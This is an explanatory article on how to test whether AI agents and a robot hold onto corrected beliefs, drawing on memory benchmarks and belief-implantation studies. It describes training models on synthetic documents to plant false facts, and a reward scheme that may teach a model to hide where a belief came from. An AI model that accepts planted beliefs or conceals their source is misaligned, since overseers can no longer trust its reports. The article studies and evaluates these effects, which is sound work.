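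TRACE also has a stricter score that requires an agent to pass all three questions about the same change. In a larger test with the model Qwen3.5-122B, TRACE passed 52.3% of the individual questions but passed all three in only 39.0% of cases. The joint score is more useful to engineers, because a robot that says the door is open but still avoids it has not fully corrected its belief.

### Checking for assumptions an answer does not state

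*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, August 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 39.5% across all 400 STALE scenarios. The model saw only about 5,700 tokens of retrieved conversation, and the retrieval step found the old and new remarks together 58% of the time. The score therefore doesn't show how Sonnet 5 would do with the full conversation, which Gemini 3.1 Pro was given.

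Sun and He then had language models check each draft answer against the memory. The obvious method is to list the claims in the draft and look for outdated ones. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method found the outdated belief in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all the answers to questions with a false premise, but in only 38% of answers to practical requests. An answer to a practical request can rely on an outdated belief without stating it. For example, a list of weekend ideas can be suited to Seattle without naming the city, which leaves no outdated claim to flag.

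Their system therefore also works in the other direction, listing what has changed about the user and checking whether the draft fits each change. An earlier version that checked in both directions raised the score from 39.5% to 68.6%. Requiring dated evidence for each change, along with other additions, raised it to 73.6%. GPT-5.5 also graded these answers, but a separate Gemini judge gave almost the same final score.

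The full system rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question for the user. Judges found most of these questions unnecessary. A version that only repaired outdated assumptions rewrote 3% of such answers and still scored 72.3% on STALE. For the robot, the same check would mean comparing its planned route with each recent correction before it sets out.

### How deeply a model holds a new belief

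A correction in a model's weights also has to hold up when someone argues against it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring "belief depth" in three ways: whether the model uses the new fact in related tasks, whether it keeps the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles that for its existing knowledge.

Researchers gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this fact in related tasks, they had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To challenge the fact, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the fact, and used another model to argue against the fact for four turns.

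They compared three ways of giving the model a fact:

- **Prompting.** With the most convincing of 20 prompts, the model used the fact in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Its internal activity still differed from its activity for facts it knew.
- **AlphaEdit.** The edited model often picked up one aspect of the fact but rarely used it in related tasks, and it did poorly under challenge too.
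- **Synthetic documents.** After training on 40,000 documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with ordinary web text, the model usually used the fact and defended it. Its internal activity was often similar to that for real knowledge.

Synthetic documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Either test alone would have given the wrong impression of what the model had learned.

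These experiments replaced true facts with false ones, whereas a correction does the opposite. A prompt saying that the east door sticks doesn't contradict anything a general language model learned in its original training, so it may hold up better than a prompt about cakes. It would hold up less well in the robot's own model if engineers had trained that model on logs describing the door as locked.

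### Two rebuttals

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a short version of the challenge. The model first says whether a claim is accurate. The user then says that reliable sources disagree and asks whether the model is sure. Next, the user says that authoritative references state the opposite. A model passes if it asserts the claim at the start and again after both rebuttals.

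In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its document so that the model would learn to accept whatever the tag contained. They then put 80 new false facts in the tag and held four conversations about each. The original model accepted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag raised this to 55%.

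The original model may have rejected the claim at the start of the other conversations, which also counts as not holding it, so the 0.6% does not show that the model gave way under pressure in them. The rewards also make the 55% harder to interpret, because they could have trained the model to hide where it got the fact without deepening its belief. Engineers who train a model to pass a test need a different test to find out whether the training worked.

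Sutradhar and Roger therefore also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity. For false facts in the tag, this signal was strong in the original model and nearly absent in the trained ones. But it did not predict which facts the model would hold after training on the documents alone, and it was only moderately predictive after the extra training.

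The rebuttals in this test were correct, so a model that passed had rejected corrections it should have accepted. The same firmness would be useful if the model were right. Engineers should challenge the robot about the east door both with and without evidence, and only the evidence should change its answer.

### The same problem in people

People also keep using information they know has been retracted. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the materials to explain the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

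The models in the STALE tests behaved similarly when they identified a fact as outdated and then planned as if it were still true. The causes may differ, since a language model often has the old statement in its context when it answers, whereas a person relies on memory.

Johnson and Seifert found that the effect was weaker when the correction offered another cause for the fire. This is a reason to tell the robot that the door sticks, and not just that it isn't locked, so that it also learns why its push failed. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a background story helped language models learn a changed fact.

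*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) applies other experiments from memory research to agents. For the strongest systems, the hardest task was keeping similar facts apart. Even a system given the right evidence answered only 89.3% of these questions correctly. In the sixth test, engineers should therefore include the doors most like the east door.

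### Side effects and relapses

General ability tests can miss the damage that a correction does to other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents that presented a single false fact as true. The models did about as well as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But when they were asked whether other invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional, the average probability of "real" was 34.3%, compared with 0.8% for the original. Documents that state a true correction might not have this effect, but engineers can check for it by asking about a few invented rooms and tenants.

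The seventh test is needed because a correction can fail later even without new evidence against it. In Choi and colleagues' example, an agent corrected its location, then got it wrong again while rewriting its summary. Relapses are also more likely after long absences. On the 60 STALE cases, TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.3% as agents were away longer and more things changed in the meantime.

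Engineers should repeat the tests after anything that could bring the old belief back, such as retraining on old logs, restoring a backup or copying memory from another robot. They should keep the questions that the robot once failed and add new ones each time, because a robot that is tested repeatedly on the same questions may learn only their answers.
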